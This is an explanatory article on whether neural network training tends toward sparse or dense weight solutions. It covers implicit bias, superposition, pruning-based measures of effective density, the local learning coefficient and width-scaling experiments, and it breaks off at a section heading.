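# Inductive biases toward sparse or dense solutions in neural network training

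## What it means for training to favour dense or sparse solutions

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, and training is the procedure that sets them. The weight values at the end of a training run are called its solution, which is dense if most of the weights are in use and sparse if only a few are. Networks often have far more weights than their task needs. *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models* (Schoots, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) examines whether training tends to use all of the weights even when fewer would do. It compares this to Parkinson's law, the adage that work expands to fill the time available for it.

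The weights belong to connections between neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron is active when its output is nonzero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. A layer's width is the number of neurons in it. One network that Schoots and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits has two inner layers, 300 and 100 neurons wide, and 266,200 weights. Making both layers five times as wide raises the number of weights to 1,931,000.

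Training usually starts from random weights. A formula called the loss scores how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples, with zero for a perfect fit. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in many small steps. Each step computes the gradient, a list of how steeply the loss would rise if each weight went up a little, and moves every weight the other way:

w_(k+1) = w_k − η ∇L(w_k)

Here w_k is the list of weights after k steps, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η is the step size, or learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) follows the same procedure but estimates the gradient from one or a few examples at each step.

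The number of weights in use does not appear in this rule. A wide network can always copy a narrow one by having the weights of its extra neurons at zero, so if a narrow network can do the task, a sparse solution also exists in the wide one. It is uncertain whether training ends there. To find out, Schoots and colleagues set the smallest weights of trained networks to zero until accuracy fell, and called the share of weights that remained the effective density.

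### Three senses of "sparse"

In the neural network literature, "sparse" has at least three meanings. It can mean that a network has few nonzero weights, that few of its neurons are active on any given input (activation sparsity), or that each neuron responds to few properties of the input, ideally just one. A layer of four neurons is enough to show how these differ.

Suppose the layer has four inputs, which indicate whether a photograph contains wheels, windows, whiskers and ears. Each input is 1 if the thing is present and 0 if it is not. Each of the four neurons has a weight of +1 on a different input and −1 on the other three, which makes 16 weights. For a photograph with only wheels, the sum is 1 for the neuron with +1 on wheels and −1 for the others, which ReLU turns into 0. All 16 weights are nonzero, but only one of the four neurons is active, and each neuron responds to one thing.

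Setting the twelve negative weights to zero leaves 4 of the 16 weights nonzero and doesn't change the outputs for any photograph that contains just one of the four things. The outputs do change for a photograph that contains all four. With 16 nonzero weights, each neuron's sum is 1 − 3 = −2, so no neuron is active, whereas with 4 nonzero weights each sum is 1, so every neuron is active.

The four remaining weights could also be arranged differently, with +1 on wheels and whiskers in the first neuron, +1 on windows and ears in the second, and none in the other two. The layer would still have only four weights, but each neuron in use would respond to two unrelated things.

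| Weights of the layer | Nonzero weights | Active neurons, one thing in the photograph | Active neurons, all four things | Things per working neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 on one input, −1 on the rest | 16 of 16 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| +1 on one input, 0 on the rest | 4 of 16 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| +1 on two inputs, two neurons idle | 4 of 16 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Real models can also be sparse in one sense but not in another. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers (the standard design for language models) with most of the weights forced to zero. In the sparsest, about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, but 1 in 4 activations is. When the researchers checked what individual units respond to, only some stood for exactly one thing. They also distinguish their models from mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their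 blocks on each input but are dense by weights, since almost all of their weights are nonzero. Schoots and colleagues' question is about weights.

### Many settings with the same loss

If every photograph in a training set had only one thing in it, the layer with 16 nonzero weights and its copy with 4 would have the same loss. Which of them training produced would then depend on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a training process more likely to end in one solution than in another that fits equally well.

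The smallest case has two weights and one training example. The inputs are 2 and 1, so the output is 2w₁ + w₂, and the target is 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit perfectly, including the sparse pair (2.5, 0) and the dense pair (2, 1). If the loss is half the squared error and gradient descent starts at (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the weights move to (1, 0.5), then (1.5, 0.75), then (1.75, 0.875), and converge to (2, 1). They stay on this line because the gradient is always a multiple of the input vector (2, 1). Gradient descent therefore reaches the dense pair, even though the loss is also zero at the sparse one.

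*Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) gives the general result that, in a linear model with more weights than examples, gradient descent from zero with a small enough step converges to the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. One large weight adds more to this sum than two weights half its size, so the solution tends to be spread out. *Deep learning* (2021) adds that from a different starting point, gradient descent converges to the fit nearest that point, so a run that starts at (2.5, 0), which already fits the data, stays there.

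Gradient descent can also give a sparse answer to the same problem. *High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Implicit Regularization* (2019) replaces each weight with a product of two numbers, w = g × l, and applies gradient descent to g and l from a start near zero. Under suitable conditions on the inputs, the run approaches the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values. In this problem that fit is (2.5, 0), which has a sum of 2.5, compared with 3 for (2, 1). If both products start at one millionth, with g equal to l and very small steps, the run ends at about (2.499, 0.0016). This happens because each product grows in proportion to its current size, and the one on the larger input grows at twice the rate. That product nearly eliminates the error while the other is still close to zero.

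Both of these biases come with the training procedure by default, without a penalty. Sparsity can also be imposed, for example by adding 0.2 times the sum of the absolute weights to the loss. In the two-weight problem, the minimum then sits at (2.45, 0), where one weight is exactly zero and the output is 4.9 instead of 5. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes this kind of explicit regularisation as trading fit for simplicity, whereas an implicit bias breaks ties among models that already fit. Gao and colleagues instead imposed sparsity with a hard constraint, zeroing all but the largest entries of each weight matrix after every training step.

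If a penalty or constraint makes a network sparse, that sparsity is not evidence of what training favours by default. Schoots and colleagues therefore trained their networks without weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights throughout training, so any tendency they found must come from something else.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that much recent theory calls a fit with small weights simple, and credits that simplicity for good performance on new data, without a theorem to connect the two. A fit that is simple in this sense need not be sparse, since the fit with the smallest sum of squares in the two-weight problem is the dense one.

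*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) proves one case for a network with actual neurons. The network has a single inner layer of ReLU neurons and has to learn a linear function, which changes along only one direction of the input. Two neurons are enough, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. With four or more, infinitely many settings of the weights fit exactly, including some whose neurons point in quite different directions and cancel one another's nonlinear parts. The gradient is zero at all of these fits, so SGD would never leave any of them. Yet when plain SGD starts from small weights, with no penalty, it turns every neuron towards one of the two useful directions and ends close to an exact fit that uses all the neurons.

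How much of the work falls to each neuron depends on where it started. Neurons whose output weights have the same sign form a group, and within a group a neuron's share is proportional to the square of

G = (|a| + b) / 2

where a is its starting output weight and b is the part of its starting input weights that points in the useful direction. Training settles these shares early, while the network's output is still close to zero. After that, all the neurons in a group grow at nearly the same rate and the shares hardly move. This is the difference from the product example, where unequal growth rates left one weight behind. In 20 runs at each of the widths 4, 16 and 64, the logarithms of the predicted and the actual shares had a correlation of at least 0.948.

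In this case, the density comes from the starting weights rather than from a preference for small weights. The exact fits with the smallest possible sum of squared weights include some that use two neurons and some that use all of them. The task is about as easy as possible, and the theorem requires very small starting weights. The theorem therefore shows that a default bias towards spreading the work across neurons exists in at least one setting, but not how common that bias is.

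### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

The number of features a neuron responds to depends on how a feature is defined. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. It uses the third, which it acknowledges is slightly circular. That definition also assumes something about how networks change as they grow, which is a problem when studying the effect of width. For most purposes, a feature can be defined more loosely as a property of the input that the network represents.

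A neuron that responds to one feature is monosemantic, and a neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that is active for images of cats and for images of cars. Clean neurons seem to be rare in language models. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to label about 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in which the later model GPT-4 produced short explanations covering more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them. (A neuron can resist a short explanation for other reasons too, so this is not a count of polysemantic neurons.)

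Superposition is one proposed explanation. The outputs of a layer with n neurons form a point in n-dimensional space, and a feature can correspond to a direction in that space. At most n directions can all be at right angles to one another. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap. These overlaps cause interference, in which one feature's presence looks like a faint presence of others. Elhage and colleagues showed in small artificial networks that interference does little harm when features seldom occur together.

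If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to be polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic in a layer with no more features than neurons. For example, two neurons could output f₁ − f₂ and f₁ + f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the values of two features. Both neurons respond to both features, but half the sum of the outputs gives f₁, half their difference gives f₂, and the two feature directions, (1, 1) and (−1, 1), are at right angles. Apart from a change of scale, this is a 45-degree rotation of a layer with one feature per neuron. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use such a rotation to argue that a definition of superposition should refer to the angles between feature directions, and that the responses of single neurons cannot establish whether a layer has superposition.

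Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident. Lecomte et al., in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, found that random starting weights sometimes assign several features to the same neuron, and that training then strengthens the overlap, even when there are more than enough neurons to represent the features separately. Neurons may also mix features because the calculation requires it. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes a four-neuron network trained to multiply two numbers, x and y. It works roughly by combining functions of x + y and x − y, so its neurons respond to both numbers although there are only two features to represent. The essay still presents superposition as a likely cause of a substantial part of the polysemanticity in practice, but according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

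### Reading a circuit off the weights

Much of the interest in whether training favours sparse or dense solutions comes from interpretability, the attempt to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Researchers look for circuits, the neurons and connections that together carry out one task. In one of the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues, the circuit that chooses whether to close a Python string with a single or double quotation mark has 12 units and 9 connections. Its four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a person can examine them all.

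The researchers also checked that such circuits are responsible for the model's performance on the task. The model still performed well when they froze everything outside a circuit at its average value, but removing the circuit's few units severely damaged performance. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a comparable overall loss.

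*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. One obstacle to explaining a weight is that it can take part in many circuits and contribute something different to each. So if ordinary training ended in sparse solutions, deleting the unused weights might do much to expose the circuits. If it ends in dense ones, researchers have to force sparsity during training or translate the network's activity into a more interpretable form before looking for circuits.

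A dense network could in principle hold a small, separate circuit for each task, though the 16-fold gap is a reason to doubt it. Having few weights is also not enough to make a network interpretable. In the layer that groups wheels with whiskers, a reader can list all four nonzero weights but still cannot tell from the neurons' outputs which of the two was in the photograph.

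## Measuring how much of a trained network is in use

One way to find out how much of a trained network is in use is to delete weights until it stops working. Magnitude pruning starts with the weights closest to zero and sets them to exactly zero. Schoots and colleagues applied it to finished networks by repeating two steps until no weights were left:

1. In each layer, set the 2% of weights with the smallest magnitude (their size regardless of sign) to zero.
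2. Measure the accuracy of the remaining network on validation data, 5,000 images kept out of the training set.

The network was not retrained at any point. The core is the number of weights left at the first step where accuracy has fallen by more than 5%, and the effective density is that number as a share of all the network's weights.

### Reading a pruning curve

Suppose a network with 266,200 weights recognises digits with 96.0% accuracy, and pruning gives these (made-up) results:

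| Weights left | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 96.0% |
| 70% | 95.9% |
| 54% | 95.2% |
| 52% | 94.8% |
| 46% | 92.3% |
| 44% | 91.1% |
| 42% | 89.6% |
| 40% | 87.5% |
| 38% | 84.3% |
| 20% | 31.0% |
| 0% | 10.0% |

A fall of 5 percentage points puts the limit at 91.0%. The network stays above this limit with 44% of its weights and drops below it with 42%, so the effective density is 42% and the core has 111,804 weights. The real networks of this size had effective densities close to this, with a mean of 43.3%.

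Schoots and colleagues do not specify whether their 5% means percentage points or a twentieth of the original accuracy. On the second reading, the limit here is 91.2%, which moves the effective density by one step, to 44%. The choice of tolerance makes more difference. With a tolerance of 1 point, the effective density is 52%, a core of about 138,000 weights. With a tolerance of 10 points, it is 38%, or about 101,000 weights. An effective density therefore means little without its tolerance, and networks have to be compared at the same tolerance.

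The procedure also removes the same fraction of weights from every layer. If one layer needs most of its weights, accuracy falls while more weights could still be removed from the other layers, so the core is larger than necessary.

### Why retraining answers a different question

Because the surviving weights keep their values, pruning in 29 steps of 2% gives the same network as a single cut of 58%. Each point on the curve is therefore a one-shot pruning of a different depth.

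Engineers who want a smaller network usually retrain it after removing connections, which lets them remove far more. Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, pruned small image classifiers in 5,000 steps and retrained them after each one. They could remove up to 98% of the connections with little loss of performance, but performance degraded rapidly without retraining. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) reports a similar result for pruning during training, where ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, stayed close to its full accuracy with 90% of its weights removed.

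These figures describe how small a network could be, not how much of the trained network was in use. In the two-weight problem from the previous section, gradient descent ended at the dense pair (2, 1). Deleting the second weight lowers the output from 5 to 4, so the trained solution was using it. But if training then continues with the first weight alone, that weight rises to 2.5 and the fit is perfect again. Pruning with retraining would therefore show that one weight is enough for the task, even though the original trained solution used two. Schoots and colleagues left out retraining for this reason.

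Results after retraining also depend on the pruning schedule. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison in which pruning in a single step worked better at low pruning ratios and gradual pruning worked better at high ones. With a fixed retraining budget, the two methods performed equally well when around 80% of the weights were removed.

The lottery ticket procedure of Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trains a network, removes some of the smallest weights, resets the rest to their values before training, and trains again, usually over several rounds. According to Pesce and colleagues, the resulting subnetwork typically has about 10% of the original weights and performs competitively when trained on its own. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large network contains a few small subnetworks, called winning tickets, whose random starting weights happen to suit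 the task. The procedure tests whether a sparse network could have learned the task from those starting weights. Even if a winning ticket has only 10% of the weights, the original training run could still have ended in a solution that uses most of them.

### Small weights that matter

Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, but a weight's effect also depends on the size of its input. A weight of 0.01 on an input of 1,000 adds 10 to a neuron's sum, while a weight of 1 on an input of 0.1 adds only 0.1. Wanda, a pruning method for language models, therefore ranks each weight by its magnitude times the typical size of its input, as *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* explains. Schoots and colleagues acknowledge that their method is unlikely to find the best subnetwork of a given size, because some small weights may be crucial and some large ones unimportant.

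Weight sizes are also partly arbitrary. If all the weights into a ReLU neuron are divided by 100 and all the weights out of it are multiplied by 100, the network computes the same function. But magnitude pruning will then remove that neuron's incoming weights among the first in their layer. Two networks with identical behaviour can therefore have different effective densities.

### What one-shot pruning measures

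Some of a network's tolerance for pruning does not depend on what it has learned. *Theoretical Guarantees for One-Shot Magnitude Pruning and Compute-Adaptive Early Exit* (Koyuncu, 2026) analyses a single neuron with random weights. It compares the direction of the weight vector before and after pruning using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. When the neuron has many inputs, removing the smallest 40% of its weights leaves a similarity of 0.982, or an angle of about 11 degrees. The change is small because the similarity depends on the squares of the weights, and the smallest 40% contribute less than 4% of the sum of squares. Removing 90% lowers the similarity to about 0.66.

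An untrained neuron with random weights can lose a large share of them without changing much, so an effective density well below 100% is weak evidence that training has made a network rely on a few weights. The similarity between the original and pruned neuron also depends only on the share of weights removed, not on how many there are. If trained networks of every size have roughly the same distribution of weights, that alone could make pruning give a similar proportion at every size. However, Koyuncu proves the result for random weights and presents them as an idealisation rather than a description of trained networks.

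In a deep network, the small errors add up. Koyuncu derives how closely the activity of a pruned random network still matches that of the original after each layer, once the surviving weights have been scaled up to make up for the lost ones. For 40% pruning, the formulas give these values:

| Function applied by each neuron | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
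| Sign (output is +1 or −1) | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.45 |

Pruning disrupts a sign neuron more than a ReLU neuron because a slight change in the sign neuron's summed input can flip its output. Koyuncu found the same order in trained image classifiers pruned without rescaling. A sign network's accuracy collapsed after mild pruning, while a seven-layer ReLU network kept its accuracy through moderate pruning. So two networks can have different effective densities because their neurons apply different functions, even if training distributed the computation equally widely in both.

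For trained networks, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Sparse Can We Prune A Deep Network*, derive a lower limit on the share of weights that has to stay:

limit = 1 − (1/D) Σ rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²)

Here D is the number of weights, and R is the distance pruning moves the network from its trained solution, which equals the square root of the sum of the squares of the removed weights. The loss rises around that solution, steeply in some directions and gently in others. Each rᵢ is the distance the network can move in one of these directions before the loss rises by more than the tolerance. If R is small compared with these distances, every term in the sum is close to 1, the limit is close to zero, and nearly all the weights can be removed. A network is thus easy to prune when the removed weights are small, the loss is flat around the solution, or the tolerance is large.

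Zhang and colleagues compared this limit with the results of one-shot pruning for eight combinations of network and image dataset. The networks needed between 0.8% and 4.3% of their weights, and the predictions were off by less than 0.6 percentage points. These shares are far below the 43.3% for the digit networks, but the researchers had added a penalty on the sum of absolute weights during training, which pushed most weights very close to zero. They note that their upper and lower limits coincide only if the removed weights are small, which not every training method ensures.

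### The collapse when pruning goes too far

Beyond some point, removing a few more weights ruins a network's accuracy. Liu, Praveen and Sheng (2026), in *Breaking the Compression Barrier*, found this pattern in two image classifiers. The accuracy of VGG16, a convolutional network, stayed fairly stable until they had removed about 98% of its individual weights, then dropped abruptly. When they removed whole channels (groups of weights that produce one output map), the drop came at about 90%. In ViT, an image transformer, it came at about 60% when they removed whole components.

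The cliffs appeared whether the network was pruned all at once or gradually, so Liu and colleagues consider the limit an intrinsic property of the model. The existence of a cliff may well be intrinsic, but its position depends on the method. In VGG16, it moved from 98% to 90% when pruning removed channels instead of individual weights. Their own method, which prunes past the cliff and then restores selected weights, also improves accuracy by up to 1.49% over ordinary pruning of individual weights.

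Retraining delays the collapse but does not prevent it. In experiments by Pesce and colleagues, a four-layer network for handwritten digits failed when less than 1% of its connections remained. They compare this to a phase transition in physics, such as the point at which a porous material has too few open channels for water to get through.

Liu and colleagues found that a few layers accounted for most of the damage. In two layers of one pruned network, more than 55% of the activations had changed sign, compared with 28% in the next layer. If the same happens in other networks, the most fragile layers would limit how much Schoots and colleagues could cut, because they cut every layer equally.

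The shape of the curve also determines how much the tolerance matters. Tolerances of 1 point and 10 points give almost the same effective density on a very steep curve, but they give densities 14 percentage points apart on the made-up curve above, which bends gradually.

### Removing neurons, or counting the redundant ones

In *Frivolous Units* (2021), Casper, Boix and colleagues studied neurons rather than weights and measured two properties. The first, prunability, is how many neurons a network can lose without much change to its output. They switched off neurons at random and checked how many test images kept the same label, allowing up to 20% of the labels to change. They did this three times and kept the best result. Checking labels is stricter than checking accuracy, because if a network starts getting five images wrong and five others right, its accuracy stays the same but ten labels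 have changed.

Random ablation does not depend on the sizes of the weights, and it takes little enough compute to use on large networks. But it measures how well a network performs after losing a typical set of neurons, which can be a poor guide to how many neurons it needs. Suppose a network uses only 5 of its 100 neurons. Random ablation would make this very sparse network look fragile, even though the other 95 neurons could be removed, because removing 10 neurons at random spares all five only 58% of the time, and removing 50 spares them less than 3% of the time.

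The second property Casper and colleagues measured is redundancy, the number of neurons whose activity can be calculated from that of others in the same layer. They recorded each layer's activity on the test images and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activity varies most. If 40 directions account for 95% of the variation in a layer of 100 neurons, they count 60 neurons as redundant. This method detects duplicate neurons that pruning can miss.

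Prunability and redundancy can come apart completely. To prove this, Casper and colleagues start with a narrow layer whose neurons have outputs u and outgoing weights θ, and construct three layers that are twice as wide but pass on exactly the same result:

| Neurons in the wide layer | Outgoing weights of the two halves | Can half the neurons go? | Is half the layer redundant? |
|---|---|---|---|
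| u and a copy of u | θ and 0 | Yes | Yes |
| u and unrelated neurons v | θ and 0 | Yes | No |
| u and a copy of u | (θ + b)/2 and (θ − b)/2 | No | Yes |

In the third layer, b is large. If θ is 2 and b is 100, a neuron and its copy have outgoing weights of 51 and −49. When both output 1, they contribute 51 − 49 = 2, as the single neuron did. If the copy is switched off, the contribution rises to 51. The copy carries no information that the original lacks, but removing it disrupts the network unless the remaining weight changes from 51 to 2.

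Magnitude pruning would also have trouble with the first layer. It removes the idle copies' outgoing weights, which are already zero. But the copies' incoming weights are as large as those of the active neurons, so many of them would stay and count towards the core. The same problem arises when two copies contribute equally. Either could replace both if its outgoing weights were doubled, but pruning without retraining doesn't make that adjustment. A large core can therefore be partly redundant.

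The redundancy measure can also miss something important, because a direction with little variation can still matter. Suppose two neurons have outputs a and a + 0.1s, where a and s vary independently and by the same amount. More than 99% of the variation lies along a single direction, so one of the neurons counts as redundant. But if the next layer gives them weights of −10 and +10, it receives −10a + 10a + s = s, which depends entirely on the small difference that the analysis discards. Casper and colleagues allowed 5% of the variation to go unexplained, and report similar trends for tolerances up to 15%. For prunability, they report similar trends for tolerances up to 50%. This consistency supports comparisons between networks more than it supports any single count.

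### Searching for the smallest subnetwork

A learning algorithm can search for the weights to keep, instead of relying on a rule such as weight size. It adjusts a mask that marks each weight as kept or removed, while the weights themselves stay fixed. The choice can then depend on how much a weight matters, regardless of its size. Schoots and colleagues propose using one such algorithm, edge-popup, on trained networks in future work.

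The search itself may do some of the learning. Schoots and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ramanujan and colleagues applied edge-popup to networks with random, untrained weights and found subnetworks that could classify small photographs with decent accuracy. The best contained around 50% of the weights, and others that worked well had between 30% and 70%. Ramanujan and colleagues suspect that the best subnetworks were about half size because there are more subnetworks of that size than of any other. With ten weights, for example, there are 252 ways to keep five but only 10 ways to keep one. If a mask can turn random weights into a working classifier, a good mask for a trained network may also reveal a solution that training never used.

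A search cannot guarantee that it has found the smallest subnetwork. A network with 266,200 weights has 2^266,200 possible masks, far too many to try. Casper and colleagues point out that even the corresponding problem for neurons is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always solves it. The size of the best mask found so far is therefore only an upper limit on the size of the smallest subnetwork.

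### The local learning coefficient

A different approach removes nothing and asks how precisely the weights have to be set. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same behaviour. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, consider all the settings near a trained solution whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the minimum. V(ε) is the volume these settings take up in the space of all possible weights. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume follows the law

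V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number. In the simplest case m is 1 and the logarithm drops out. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings with a loss below ε form a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁² and the second weight has no effect, they form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. In general, each direction in which the loss grows quadratically adds ½, and a direction in which it stays flat adds nothing. Directions in which the loss rises more slowly near the minimum add less than ½. For example, λ is ¼ for the loss w₁²w₂⁴. The coefficient is therefore roughly half the number of independent directions that the data determine. A low value means that many nearby settings have almost as low a loss.

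The definition depends on how the volume shrinks, so it doesn't require choosing a tolerance. Smooth, reversible changes of the weights' coordinates don't affect the coefficient, so the rescaled ReLU neuron from earlier has the same coefficient as the original. Schoots and colleagues suggest a measure of this kind as another way to capture a model's "true" size.

For large networks, researchers have to estimate the coefficient. Lau and colleagues let the weights wander randomly near the trained solution, held back by a pull towards it, and record how much the loss rises on average:

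λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss nearby − loss at the solution)

where n is the number of training examples. In deep linear networks, which have no ReLU and for which the true values are known, the estimates were accurate for up to 100 million weights. For an ordinary image classifier no true value was available, so the researchers only compared networks with one another. Neubauer and Assis, in a small project on toy models of superposition, warn that the absolute estimates depend heavily on the settings of the estimation procedure and are not meaningful in themselves. This brings back some of the arbitrariness that the definition avoids. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes estimating the local volume itself instead of the exponent, which takes far fewer samples.

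Some evidence links the coefficient to how far a network can be compressed. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They compressed the models by storing each weight with fewer bits or by replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones, and measured how far they could go before the loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimated coefficients were generally harder to compress. When the compression used fewer bits per weight, the relationship was nearly linear over much of training.

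However, a network can be compressible without having few nonzero weights. In the two-weight problem, the loss is zero everywhere on the line 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 and grows with the square of the distance from it. The local learning coefficient is therefore ½ at every point of the line, including both the sparse pair (2.5, 0) and the dense pair (2, 1). This value correctly indicates that the data fix only one combination of the weights, but it can't be used to tell which of the two solutions training has reached. Magnitude pruning can distinguish them, because removing the second weight leaves the output at 5 for the sparse pair but lowers it to 4 for the dense pair.

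## Widening a network to see whether the part in use grows

A single measurement of effective density is not enough to tell whether training favours dense solutions. If a network needs 43% of its weights after training, the task may require that many, or training may have spread an easy task over more weights than necessary. To separate these explanations, Schoots and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same task at several widths. Their null hypothesis is that the core stays the same size as the network widens, so the effective density falls in inverse proportion to the total number of weights.

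The test is fair because a narrow network's solution also fits inside a wider one, with the weights of the extra neurons at zero. For example, if a digit network with inner layers of 30 and 10 neurons is copied into one with layers of 1,500 and 500, pruning could remove 98% of the weights in each layer of the wide network without changing its outputs. A wide network therefore never needs a larger core to match a narrow one, but it might need one to do better, so the comparison is cleanest between networks that perform equally well.

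### Widths from a tenth to five times the default

Schoots and colleagues used three architectures. They trained a fully connected network, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. They trained the other two on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. One is a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights called filters across the image, so its width is the number of filters. The other is a ResNet, a convolutional network whose blocks add their output to their input.

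The widths were 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 times the default, except that the convolutional network and the ResNet were too large to train at 5 times on a single GPU. At each width, the researchers combined 10 random seeds for the starting weights with 5 random splits of the data. They used no weight decay, and pruned the finished networks without retraining. The fully connected network gave these results:

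| Width | All weights | Measured density | Density under the null hypothesis | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23,920 | 70.6% | 100% | about 16,900 |
| 0.5 | 125,600 | 50.7% | 91.0% | about 63,700 |
| 1 | 266,200 | 43.3% | 43.3% | about 115,300 |
| 2 | 592,400 | 39.0% | 19.5% | about 231,000 |
| 5 | 1,931,000 | 32.2% | 6.0% | about 622,000 |

Each predicted density is the size of the core at the default width divided by the network's total number of weights, capped at 100%. The core column gives the measured density multiplied by the number of weights. At 5 times the default width, the core is larger than the whole unpruned network at twice the default width. The pruned convolutional networks and ResNets at twice the default width are also larger than their unpruned counterparts at the default width.

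Better performance can't explain why the part in use grew in the fully connected network, because Schoots and colleagues stopped training at the same loss, 0.2, at every width. The narrowest network reached that loss with fewer than half as many weights as training images, and about 30% of its weights could still be removed. If the widest network had used only as many weights as the narrowest had left after that removal, its effective density would have been about 0.9%.

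For all four combinations of architecture and optimiser, the differences in core size were statistically significant, with p-values below 0.0001. A p-value only counts against a perfectly constant core, however. To describe how fast the core grows, its size can be written as a constant times the total number of weights raised to a power β:

β = log(core of widest / core of narrowest) / log(weights of widest / weights of narrowest)

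β is 0 under the null hypothesis and 1 if the core grows in proportion to the network. In the fully connected network, the core grows about 36.8-fold while the total number of weights grows 80.7-fold, so β is log 36.8 / log 80.7, or about 0.82. At that exponent, doubling the number of weights multiplies the core by about 1.77.

| Network | Optimiser | Density, narrowest to widest | β |
|---|---|---|---|
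| Fully connected | SGD | 70.6% to 32.2% | 0.82 |
| Convolutional | Adam | 77.8% to 36.4% | 0.87 |
| Convolutional | Adagrad | 55.8% to 29.5% | 0.89 |
| ResNet | SGD | 55.0% to 54.4% | 1.0 |

Adam and Adagrad are versions of gradient descent that adapt the step size for each weight. These exponents are rough because each is calculated from only the narrowest and widest networks. For the fully connected network, changing the density at the greatest width by one standard deviation in either direction gives values between 0.78 and 0.86. The growth also isn't always even. With Adagrad, density falls almost entirely between 0.1 and 0.5 times the default width, and β is about 0.97 from there to twice the default.

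The convolutional results are a little harder to interpret because Schoots and colleagues stopped training at the lowest validation loss. With Adam, this left networks of different widths with different accuracies before pruning. With Adagrad, the validation losses were similar across widths, and the core still grew almost in proportion to the network.

All four exponents are much closer to 1 than to 0, but networks that have learned nothing should also have an exponent of 1. Koyuncu's analysis showed that the damage from pruning random weights depends on the share removed, regardless of width. This rule is only approximate for narrow neurons, whose results varied widely in simulations.

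So the results of Schoots and colleagues are strong evidence that training does not settle on a small core of fixed size. They are weaker evidence that training puts the extra weights to use, since a similar exponent could arise if many weights stayed close to their random starting values.

### The ResNet's missing weights

The ResNet appears to follow strict proportion, but its weight count only doubles, from 443,122 to 886,194, when the width doubles. The number of weights in a layer between two inner layers should roughly quadruple, because doubling the width doubles both the layer's inputs and its outputs.

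The first convolutional layer accounts for 99.8% of the published count of 443,122. Each of its 16 filters has 27 weights, for a 3 × 3 patch in three colours, and is applied at 1,024 positions in the image, which gives 442,368 connections. The published figure therefore counts each stored weight once for every position. It also seems to leave out the six convolutional layers in the residual blocks. With the usual 3 × 3 filters, each of these would store 2,304 weights, but only 754 of the count remains after the first layer.

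If each stored weight counts once and the blocks are included, the ResNet has about 14,400 weights at the default width and about 56,500 at twice that width. The null hypothesis then predicts a density of about 13.6% for the wider network instead of the published 26.4%. The measured density was 54.4%, so the correction strengthens the case against the null hypothesis. It doesn't affect the measured densities, because pruning removes the same percentage from every layer however the weights are counted. With the density almost unchanged, β also stays close to 1.

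The correction undermines one explanation of the result. Schoots and colleagues point out that the ResNet's pruning curves overlap more than the fully connected network's, and that its weight count grows more slowly with width. With the blocks included, the count grows faster. A more serious possibility is that the pruning skipped the blocks too. The result would then mostly describe a first layer with 432 stored weights, so the ResNet result deserves less confidence than the fully connected one.

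The convolutional network's count has the same quirk, but it includes every layer. The published count at the default width is 43.8 million, while the network stores about 4.3 million weights. Recounting leaves its two exponents at about 0.87 and 0.89.

### Counting neurons instead of weights

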